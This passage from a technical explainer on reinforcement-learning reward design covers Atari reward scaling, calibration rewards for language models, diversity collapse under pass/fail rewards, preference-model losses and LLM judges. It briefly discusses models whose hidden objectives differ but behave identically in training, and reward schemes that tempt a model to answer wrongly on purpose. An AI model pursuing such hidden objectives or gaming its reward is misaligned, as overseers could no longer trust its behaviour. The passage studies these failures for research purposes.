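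In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent had the more accurate reward but did worse than the clipped agent. It learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting, because both agents gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. This led the Pop-Art agent to favour the large immediate reward over the better strategy. Clipping happened to compensate for the short horizon by reducing the mothership's reward.

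Later comparisons also gave mixed results. Hessel and colleagues used a different learning algorithm in their 2019 experiments, and clipping did better than Pop-Art overall, although agents trained with clipped rewards got stuck on poor policies in some games, including Centipede. The researchers suggest that frequent scoring is a good guide to playing well in many Atari games, and that clipping may also affect how agents explore and how much risk they take.

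Pop-Art was more useful when one agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) normalised each game with its own mean and standard deviation so that games with large scores wouldn't dominate the updates. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human player is 100, the median score with unclipped rewards was 107 per cent with Pop-Art and 0.3 per cent without it. With clipped rewards, it was 111 per cent with Pop-Art and 60 per cent without it. Clipping alone wasn't enough because games also differ in how often they give rewards.

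### Rewards that grow during a game

Pop-Art uses one scale for a whole game, so small rewards can have little effect on learning once the agent finds large ones. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, built a test called Ponglantis, which starts as Pong and switches to the game Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. The Pop-Art agent made no real progress beyond Pong, probably because its scale σ became so large as soon as it reached Atlantis that the differences between good and bad play in Pong almost disappeared from the training signal. Rewards also grow in Video Pinball, though less sharply, because a bonus multiplier increases until the player loses a ball. This may partly explain why Pop-Art lowered scores there.

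Dann and Thangarajah's solution splits each reward into several parts, each between −1 and 1. The parts cover successive bands of the scale, with widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two bands and seven eighths of the third, so it becomes (1, 1, 0.875, 0, …). The network predicts each part's future total separately, and the agent adds the predictions, weighting each by the width of its band. Small rewards keep their own part of the training signal, however large other rewards become. This agent got much further in Ponglantis, and it clearly beat both Pop-Art and another established method in three of six ordinary Atari games.

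That other method, from Pohlen and colleagues, compresses the predicted totals with a function that grows roughly like a square root:

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

Unlike clipping, h never gives two different totals the same value. Pohlen and colleagues prove that h leaves the best policy unchanged if the game has no randomness. With randomness, h can make the agent avoid risk, even though it still ranks every total correctly. Suppose one action always earns 40 points, another is equally likely to earn 100 or nothing, and the game ends after either. The gamble averages 50 points, but h(40) is about 5.8 and the average of h(100) and h(0) is about 5.0, so the agent chooses the safe 40.

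No single scale was best for all of the games. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Return-based Scaling* that clipping can make it impossible to learn the best policy, but one of their agents estimated future totals for both clipped and unclipped scores, at five discount rates. Before each game, it chose the estimate whose policy seemed likely to earn the highest true score.

### Guessing under a right/wrong reward

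Like a clipped score in Bowling, a right/wrong reward for a language model leaves out important differences. A model gets 1 whether it knows the answer or guesses correctly, and 0 whether it gives a wrong answer or an honest "I don't know".

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model with probability p of answering correctly then has an expected reward of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering earns more on average whenever p is above zero. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns 0.25 on average, so training favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

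A third reward level changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining still earns 0, the expected reward for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75 per cent. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two correct guesses, five wrong answers and one abstention. Under right/wrong reward, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the abstention's advantage is +0.44 and a wrong answer's is −0.73, so training makes abstaining more likely.

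A fixed penalty sets one threshold for every use of the model, although a doctor may need more certainty than a quiz player. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. If c is now 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

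| Answer | Stated confidence | Right/wrong reward | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 25% | 1 | 0.44 |
| Wrong | 25% | 0 | −0.06 |
| Wrong | 100% | 0 | −1 |

For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the best policy states its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains no reward by giving a worse answer to make its confidence easier to judge.

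Some other ways of scoring confidence do give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier score alone were the reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration carried this risk. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always remove it. With the logarithmic score, another standard measure, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Combining the Brier score with a correctness reward avoids this because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, the reward for a correct answer.

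### What the calibration reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with GRPO. One set of runs used mathematics problems. Another used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

*Calibration error* here is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over ten bands of answers sorted by confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. The last two columns below show average results on tasks from outside the training subject.

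| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right/wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
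| Mathematics: with Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The calibration reward greatly reduced overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy on the training subject. The right/wrong reward worsened calibration on other tasks but improved it on the training subject, apparently only because the model became more accurate. Its calibration error there was 0.37 at 63 per cent accuracy, which is what a model would get if it claimed complete certainty every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

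The model trained on right/wrong reward never had to state its confidence during training, so part of the improvement could come from practice at doing so. In the calibration runs, the model was also instructed to analyse its uncertainty. Giving the right/wrong model the same instruction reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the gain came from training, not the instruction.

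An alternative is to keep the reward unchanged and train a second model to predict whether the first is right. This reduced the error to 0.07 on HotpotQA, but only to 0.24 on other tasks, and it requires running two large models. The calibration reward also left a large average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, and the model trained with it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

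### Many policies with the highest score

A pass/fail reward leaves much of a policy's behaviour undetermined, even when the policy answers every question correctly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every policy that produces only correct outcomes earns the maximum expected reward of 1. If a problem has at least two correct solutions, there are infinitely many such policies. One always writes the same solution, and another uses all of them equally often. Since these policies earn the same reward, something else about the training has to determine which one emerges.

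Without a KL penalty, the policy gradient's tendency to push common outcomes harder than rare ones influences which behaviour is learned. Suppose two correct answers earn the same reward, and a policy gives one with probability 0.4, the other with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer otherwise. In a tabular policy, the more common correct answer initially gets four times the push of the other. If we follow the exact gradient, the odds between them grow from 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1 when the policy is right 90 per cent of the time, and to 30 to 1 at 99 per cent, so the policy loses variety.

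A KL penalty should prevent this, because the policy that best balances reward against the penalty preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outcomes. Dymetman shows that as the penalty's coefficient β approaches zero, this policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the starting policy with all incorrect outcomes removed. In one example, the starting policy gives three correct answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and is wrong half the time. The filtered model doubles these probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Of all the policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of 0.69, compared with 2.30 for always giving the first answer.

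A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Writing one memorised solution requires only the right next token at each step, whereas reproducing many solutions in their original proportions requires coordinating probabilities across every possible continuation. In that case, a small β makes even a slight advantage in accuracy outweigh a large loss of variety. Dymetman compares a policy that is 93 per cent correct and close to the filtered model with one that is 98 per cent correct but gives a single answer 88 per cent of the time. By his formula, the less varied policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.06.

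He illustrates the mechanism with a tiny language model that writes strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is correct if its first and last digits match, but the model chooses the last digit based only on the middle one. With β at 0.2, training put 97 per cent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about half of its probability to the other six correct strings, which training made very unlikely.

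The same tiny model could have kept more variety, but it would have been much less accurate. The policy it can represent that is closest to the filtered model, by one standard measure, is correct only 39 per cent of the time. In this example, the model can reach high accuracy only by losing variety. Dymetman calls his general argument a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. He also found that a model able to represent the filtered model could still collapse if training used a small β from the start. Starting with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

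This may explain a pattern that several studies cited by Dymetman report in real language models. Compared with the starting model, a model trained with pass/fail rewards is more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but can be less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. For example, a policy that has a 20 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt has a 97 per cent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 16 attempts. A policy that always solves 60 per cent of problems and never solves the rest is three times as accurate on a single attempt, but still solves only 60 per cent of problems when given 16 attempts at each.

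Losing variety can hurt a policy on new problems, because a policy that has kept only one method may fail every time if that method doesn't work. It does no harm on a problem where every attempt is correct.

A finer reward can remove the ambiguity about which policy is optimal, but it can also remove variety from the policy's solutions. If one solution scores higher than all others and there is no KL penalty, the only optimal policy is one that always produces that solution. This is desirable if the solution really is better, but not if the difference in score is arbitrary. Instead of a finer reward, Dymetman suggests changing the training objective to measure how well the policy covers the filtered model. He cites experiments, including some he worked on, in which such objectives preserved more variety.

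### Models that behave the same in training

Policies that produce different correct solutions behave differently, so a finer reward could score one of them higher. Hubinger and colleagues describe a harder case, in which models pursue different objectives but behave identically during training. Training selects models by scoring their behaviour, so the training objective can't favour one of these models over another.

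In their example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A model that tries to keep the lamp lit and a model that tries to press the button as often as possible both press it constantly, so they earn the same reward. The delay makes it possible to work out that the reward comes from the lamp, but this doesn't help training choose between the models. Measuring the lamp's brightness more precisely wouldn't help either. It would help to add situations in which the button is disconnected and a switch controls the lamp, because the two models would then act differently.

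The calibration reward works similarly. A score based only on the answer, however fine, cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge when both produce the same words. Damani and colleagues therefore required the model to state its confidence as well, so that guessing and knowing could produce different outputs for the reward to measure.

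## How can a reward model learn how much better one answer is?

Reward models usually learn from labels that record only which of two answers a person preferred. But a policy gradient also uses the size of the gap between the answers' rewards, so it matters whether that gap reflects a real difference in quality.

### What a preference label leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap s between two answers' rewards into a probability, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), that a rater prefers the first. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Conversely, if 73 out of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the gap that fits best is log(73/27), or about 1, so a reward model can use the amount of disagreement among raters to learn how far apart two answers are.

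Large datasets rarely contain 100 verdicts on one pair. For a single verdict, training minimises the loss −log σ(s), where s is now the preferred answer's reward minus the other's. The loss is 0.69 when s is 0, 0.31 when s is 1 and 0.05 when s is 3, and it keeps falling as s grows. The best fit to one verdict is therefore an infinite gap in reward, whether the rater's preference was slight or overwhelming. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that preference strength is hard to infer from choices alone when each pair appears only once.

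A reward model can partly learn how much better one answer is by generalising across pairs. It scores answers by features that many of them share, so labels on similar pairs act like repeated votes on one pair. If raters prefer an explanation with a worked example 73 per cent of the time, a reward model that can't distinguish the exceptions will learn a score gap of about 1. This fails if the model memorises individual labels, because it can then widen every gap. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

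Even a well-fitted gap measures how consistently people prefer an answer, which doesn't always match how much better the answer is. If nearly everyone prefers the version of an answer with a typo corrected, the Bradley–Terry model assigns a large gap to a trivial improvement.

### Margins, weights and offsets

Many raters do record the strength of their preference, for example by choosing between "slightly better" and "much better". Lambert says that the most common practice is to throw this information away and keep only the direction. The simplest way to use it is to add a margin m to the loss:

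−log σ(s − m)

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chat models, used four ratings from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". The loss subtracts a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, and stronger preferences get larger margins. With a margin of 3, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.31, so training pushes much harder to widen the gap. Meta's researchers found that the margin improved the reward model's accuracy, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

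However, a margin sets no upper limit on the gap between two answers' scores. The loss for a "slightly better" pair still falls as the gap grows, so it doesn't keep small differences small. In *Llama 2*, the margin also made the reward model's scores more extreme and split them into two clusters, and a larger margin split them further. The paper warns that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes. Meta dropped the margin a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the data grew.

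*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies the same idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π/π_ref) as an answer's reward, which is a constant β times the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training. The offset version subtracts a required gap, or offset, from the difference between the two answers' rewards. The offset is typically the logarithm of the difference between their quality scores, so a score difference of 1 gives an offset of 0, and a difference of 4 gives 1.39.

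The offset helped most when data was scarce. When Amini and colleagues trained a model to write less toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were closer. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred the offset version's output in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of comparisons at five levels of sampling randomness. With 100 prompts at each level, only the 62 per cent result is clearly different from an even split.

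A third option is to multiply the loss by the strength of preference:

−m · log σ(s)

This has the same effect as repeating a pair in the data when one answer is strongly preferred. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and compared it with the alternatives on the same prompts and answers, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on *RewardBench* was 92.7 per cent with the weighted loss and 91.5 per cent with either the plain loss or the margin loss. NVIDIA's researchers kept the weighted loss for the reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

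The advantage largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained policies with the matching versions of DPO. On Arena Hard, a test of helpfulness on difficult prompts, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

Weighting has the same limitation as a margin, since a single verdict still fits best with an infinite gap. *Soft labels* remove it by treating a rating as a probability p that the preferred answer is really better:

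−p · log σ(s) − (1 − p) · log σ(−s)

This loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is log(p/(1 − p)). If p is 95 per cent for "much better" and 75 per cent for "slightly better", the target gaps are 2.9 and 1.1. The developer has to choose these percentages, and they may not match what raters meant. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of each preference from the data instead of asking raters. On strongly preferred pairs, adding a margin alone helped little because the gaps were already large, but combining a margin with soft labels worked well.

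### Learning where one rating ends and the next begins

An *ordinal model* learns from the data how large a gap each rating stands for. It divides the line of possible gaps with thresholds ζ, and the probability of a rating is

P(rating k) = σ(ζ_upper − s) − σ(ζ_lower − s)

where ζ_lower and ζ_upper are the thresholds on either side of that rating. Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2:

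| Rating | Probability at a gap of 1 | Probability at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer clearly better | 27% | 73% |
| First answer slightly better | 35% | 19% |
| About equal | 20% | 5% |
| Second answer slightly better | 13% | 2% |
| Second answer clearly better | 5% | 1% |

The loss is the negative log probability of the person's rating. A rating of "slightly better" is now evidence against a gap of 3 as well as a gap of 0, so training can narrow a gap that is too wide.

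In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained ordinal reward models on two datasets with seven levels of preference, from −3 to +3. They started from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and the table averages the results over the six combinations of dataset and model. RM-Bench is another benchmark of ranking accuracy.

| Method | *RewardBench* | RM-Bench |
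|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Weighted loss | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal, same thresholds in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds for each direction | 75.1 | 60.1 |

The ordinal model with symmetric thresholds had the best average, but it came first in only three of the six set-ups on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench. The two ordinal versions differ by just three adjustable numbers, yet their RewardBench averages are 3.4 points apart. This suggests that results vary a good deal between runs, and Afsharrad and colleagues used only one random seed.

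In one set-up, the symmetric ordinal model ranked 282 *RewardBench* pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. The average gap between the two scores in a wrongly ranked pair was 0.5 for the ordinal model and 3.8 for the plain one. Some of the difference in gaps may come from the scale of the scores. The ordinal method penalises large thresholds, which also limits the rewards, whereas the plain model had no such limit and trained for eight passes through the data. GRPO would cancel any difference that came only from scale.

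Predicting the ratings is a more direct test of whether a reward model has learned how much better one answer is. On 448 new pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact level 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 73 per cent of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to finished reward models trained with the other losses. The best of these came within one level 49 per cent of the time. They predicted the exact level only 11 to 16 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing among seven levels would, so the gaps between their scores carried little information about the strength of a preference.

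### Allowing ties

An ordinal model with one threshold in each direction has three ratings: first better, tie and second better. This is the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out. In the usual notation, the probability that the first answer wins is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + θ · exp(r₂))

where θ is at least 1 and larger values make ties more common. With θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The data must include pairs that raters were allowed to call equal.

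Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) show in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that a plain Bradley–Terry model underestimates the gaps between answers if raters have to choose even when they consider two answers equal. They assume that raters pick at random in such cases, which adds as many wins for the worse answer as for the better one. Suppose θ is 3, so that raters would call two equally good answers a tie half the time. The model then estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.77 and a true gap of 3 as 2.54.

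The answers stay in the same order, and the ratio between those two gaps changes only from 3.0 to 3.3. After GRPO's rescaling, such a change would have little effect on training. A stronger reason to record ties is that they provide examples of answers that should get the same score, as specificity requires. Viswanathan and colleagues instead group a reward model's scores after training. Liu and colleagues found that a model with ties outperformed plain Bradley–Terry, but they used ties labelled by language models because human preference data with ties is scarce.

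*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to use either the Rao–Kupper model or an alternative that Davidson proposed in 1970. Davidson's model keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in Bradley–Terry. In both models, a tie is most likely when the gap between the two rewards is small, so training on a tie pulls them together.

### Rating answers one at a time

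Raters can also score each answer separately, for instance from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The reward model then learns by *regression*, minimising the squared error

(r − rating)²

This gives every answer a target, so the gap between two answers follows directly from their ratings. The scores also have a fixed meaning, with 4 standing for a perfectly helpful answer. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model gave *RewardBench* answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

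Rating answers separately misses small differences between them. Raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored answers individually and also compared them in pairs. In 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one answer. Otherwise the two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in scores and the strength of preference.

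A reward model trained by regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 per cent on *RewardBench*, about the same as the 92.7 per cent for one trained with the weighted preference loss. Training first on ratings and then on weighted preferences gave 93.7 per cent, which suggests that each kind of label contains information the other lacks.

### Predicting a range of scores

A single score cannot show whether raters agree. A joke that every rater gives a 3 has the same average as a joke that half the raters give a 1 and the rest give a 5. Bradley–Terry cannot represent this difference, because it is equivalent to adding random noise with the same spread to every answer's reward and picking the answer with the higher total. Amini and colleagues use this equivalence to derive their offset, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley–Terry as a special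 case of a model that predicts distributions.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) predicts several *quantiles* of the score. The 90 per cent quantile, for example, is the value that 90 per cent of ratings should fall below. Quantile regression needs numerical ratings, and its loss for a quantile τ with prediction q is

τ · (rating − q) if the rating is above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − rating) if it is below

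At τ = 0.9, the penalty for predicting one point too low is nine times the penalty for predicting one point too high, which pushes q up to the 90th percentile.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses the median prediction as the reward in GRPO and gives less weight to the advantages of answers whose predicted range is wide. A small gap between two confidently scored answers can therefore count for more than the same gap between two uncertain ones, which isn't possible when each answer gets only a single number.

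### Which pairs to train on

A reward model has to judge the answers that the policy writes, and these change during training. Meta's researchers therefore kept collecting new preferences on answers from the latest version of Llama 2-Chat. Lambert describes using preference pairs from the current family of models as important but poorly documented. Razin and colleagues found that training the reward model on the policy's own answers increased both reward variance and accuracy on those answers. Meta also kept public datasets of pairs from other sources in its training data, because they did no visible harm and might help the reward model generalise.

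As a policy improves, its answers become harder to tell apart. *Llama 2* reports that the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose over time. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 80.7 per cent of pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5 per cent of those rated "better", 60.9 per cent of those rated "slightly better" and 54.7 per cent of those rated "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta's researchers thought the clearest pairs mattered most for improving the policy, and for Llama 3 they removed pairs with similar answers.

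Some close pairs may be worth keeping. Under the plain loss, the gradient that widens the gap s between two rewards has size 1 − σ(s). This is 0.5 when the rewards are equal but only 0.007 once the gap reaches 5, so a reward model soon learns very little from easy pairs. Close pairs also provide evidence that some gaps are small. If raters split 60 to 40 on a certain kind of difference, the right gap is about 0.4, and the model learns this from their disagreement. A reward model trained only on clear wins may exaggerate minor differences.

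Close pairs are mislabelled more often, but a reversed label matters less for them because the right gap is near zero either way. By contrast, if the current gap is 5 in favour of the better answer, a reversed label produces a push of size 0.993, about 150 times that of a correct label on the same pair.

A reward model can also learn from comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that these comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and that they helped most when the answers to each prompt were too similar.

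### How finely people can rate

The methods above can learn only as much about the strength of a preference as the ratings contain. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people usually judged each pair on a six-point scale, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones.

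Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those three were far apart. Agreement rose to 0.84, and to 0.88 after they also removed pairs with an average rating near zero. But keeping the most similar ratings necessarily raises agreement, so the higher figures are a better measure of consistency in the cleaned data than of agreement among the raters.

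If preference strengths and raters' errors both follow a bell curve, and the errors are independent, the raw agreement of 0.49 means that one rating carries roughly 0.5 bits of information about the true strength of preference. A six-point scale could carry up to 2.6 bits. Keeping only the direction of the rating would leave about 0.3 bits, so recording strength is worthwhile even with this much noise. Averaging three raters would give about 1 bit, a larger gain than any number of extra levels could provide with a single rater.

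Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four ratings per pair. Their method ranks a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. The probability of a ranking is

∏ⱼ exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σ_{k≥j} exp(s_k))

where sⱼ is the reward gap in the j-th strongest comparison. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, placed last, which teaches the model to give the preferred answer the higher reward. With only one comparison in the group, the formula is Bradley–Terry again.

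Ranking answer pairs by how many of the four raters agreed improved accuracy on *RewardBench 2* by 3.0 points over plain Bradley–Terry, averaged over 30 runs. It also matched the plain model's final result with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Ranking pairs by whether each rater called the preference "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The method compared only labels from the same rater, so differences in how people use the words can't explain the weak result. Ranking by response time didn't help, although other research has linked response time to strength of preference. This is possibly because the recorded times included writing justifications.

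Raters who agree with each other can still share a bias. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, certain formatting and flattery among the common biases. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second answer 41.6 per cent of the time and the first 36.5 per cent, which may partly reflect the order in which they read the answers. Adding more raters with the same biases would make the average rating more stable but no closer to true quality.

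## How can a language-model judge or a rubric give finer scores?

Training a reward model requires a large set of labelled answers. Developers without those labels often ask an existing language model to act as a judge and mark each answer, for instance from 1 to 10. Judges tend to use only a few of the marks, so many answers tie. Developers can get finer scores by using the probabilities the judge assigns to each mark instead of the mark it writes, by asking it several times, by having it compare answers, or by giving it a rubric of specific criteria.

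### Why judges use so few marks

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 answers on several scales. On the scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and 75 to 99.6 per cent of the scores they gave were multiples of five.

| Scale | Effective levels | Chance that two answers tie | Prompts with a tie for the top mark |
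|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | About 2 | 50–58% | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 3–4 | 24–30% | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 7–10 | 10–14% | 40–47% |

(The effective number of levels is 1 divided by the chance of a tie. It is the number of equally used marks that would produce as many ties.)

These answers came from many different models, about four for each prompt. A single policy's attempts at one prompt usually differ less, so ties are probably more common in training.

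Ties occur partly because a judge assigns a probability to every possible mark but normally writes only the most likely one. If it gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, it writes 7, just as it would if it gave 7 a probability of 95 per cent.

Judges also tend to give high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 preferred one. On a 1–10 scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look good when a judge sees them one at a time.

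Judges may compress the scale from both ends. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges scored exam essays on which human marks ranged from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. GRPO's rescaling would undo compression that was uniform across the scale, but it can't separate answers with the same score. In an extreme case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 could use half marks but gave each of 15 law essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written justifications were coherent.

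A longer scale helps only if the judge can use the extra marks accurately. When Girrbach and colleagues replaced a 1–5 scale with a 1–10 scale, ties fell from 42.5 to 27.1 per cent of pairs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. Correct rankings rose by 11.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.3, so the judge resolved most of the broken ties correctly. For InternLM2.5 20B, ties fell from 69.0 to 33.8 per cent, but correct rankings rose by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8, which is no better than chance. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, likewise found that stronger and larger judges generally handle changes to the scale better.

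### Taking the expected mark

The judge's probabilities contain more detail than the mark it writes. The *expected mark* is their weighted average,

Σ s · p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of mark s. If a judge gives one answer a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of an 8, the expected mark is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4. If it gives another answer an 80 per cent chance of a 7 and a 20 per cent chance of a 6, the expected mark is 6.8. The written mark would be 7 for both. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that many different sets of probabilities share the same most likely mark, so keeping only that mark discards information.

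*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods across four judges and several ways of asking for a judgement. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows results for judges that scored each answer separately on a 1–9 scale, with ties counted as half right. The MT-Bench pairs are those on which human raters were unanimous.

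| Judge | Benchmark | Most likely mark | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *RewardBench* | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *RewardBench* | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

On *RewardBench*, GPT-4o's written marks on a 1–9 scale tied on 17 per cent of pairs. With a 99-mark scale, ties rose to 20 per cent. The expected mark correctly ranked 72 per cent of the pairs that had tied on the 1–9 scale, so the extra detail was informative but far from reliable.

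Expected marks work less well if the judge explains its reasoning first. By the end of the explanation, the judge usually puts most of its probability on one mark, so the expected mark is close to that mark. Reasoning reduced the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities by more than half. It lowered the accuracy of the expected mark on *RewardBench* from 79.3 to 72.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 88.0 to 87.4 for GPT-4o.

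Another option is to ask the judge whether an answer is good and use its probability of "yes" as the score. Girrbach and colleagues found that this ranked pairs about as well as the expected mark or better than ordinary marks, but it matched 1–5 ratings poorly because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

### Averaging repeated judgements

If developers sample a judge's score instead of taking the most likely one, the same answer can get different scores. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Averaging several sampled scores reduces this random error and allows scores between whole numbers.

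Suppose the judge from the earlier example gives a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. A single mark has a standard deviation of 0.49. The average of eight independent marks has a standard deviation of 0.17 and can take nine values from 7 to 8. Over the whole 1–10 scale, k marks have 9k + 1 possible totals, which is 73 for eight marks and 289 for 32.

If a judge marks the same answer many times, the average approaches its expected mark. When the judge doesn't reason first, one call is enough to calculate that expected mark from the probabilities it assigns to the possible marks. Repeated sampling is more useful for a judge that reasons first, because each new line of reasoning can lead to a different mark.

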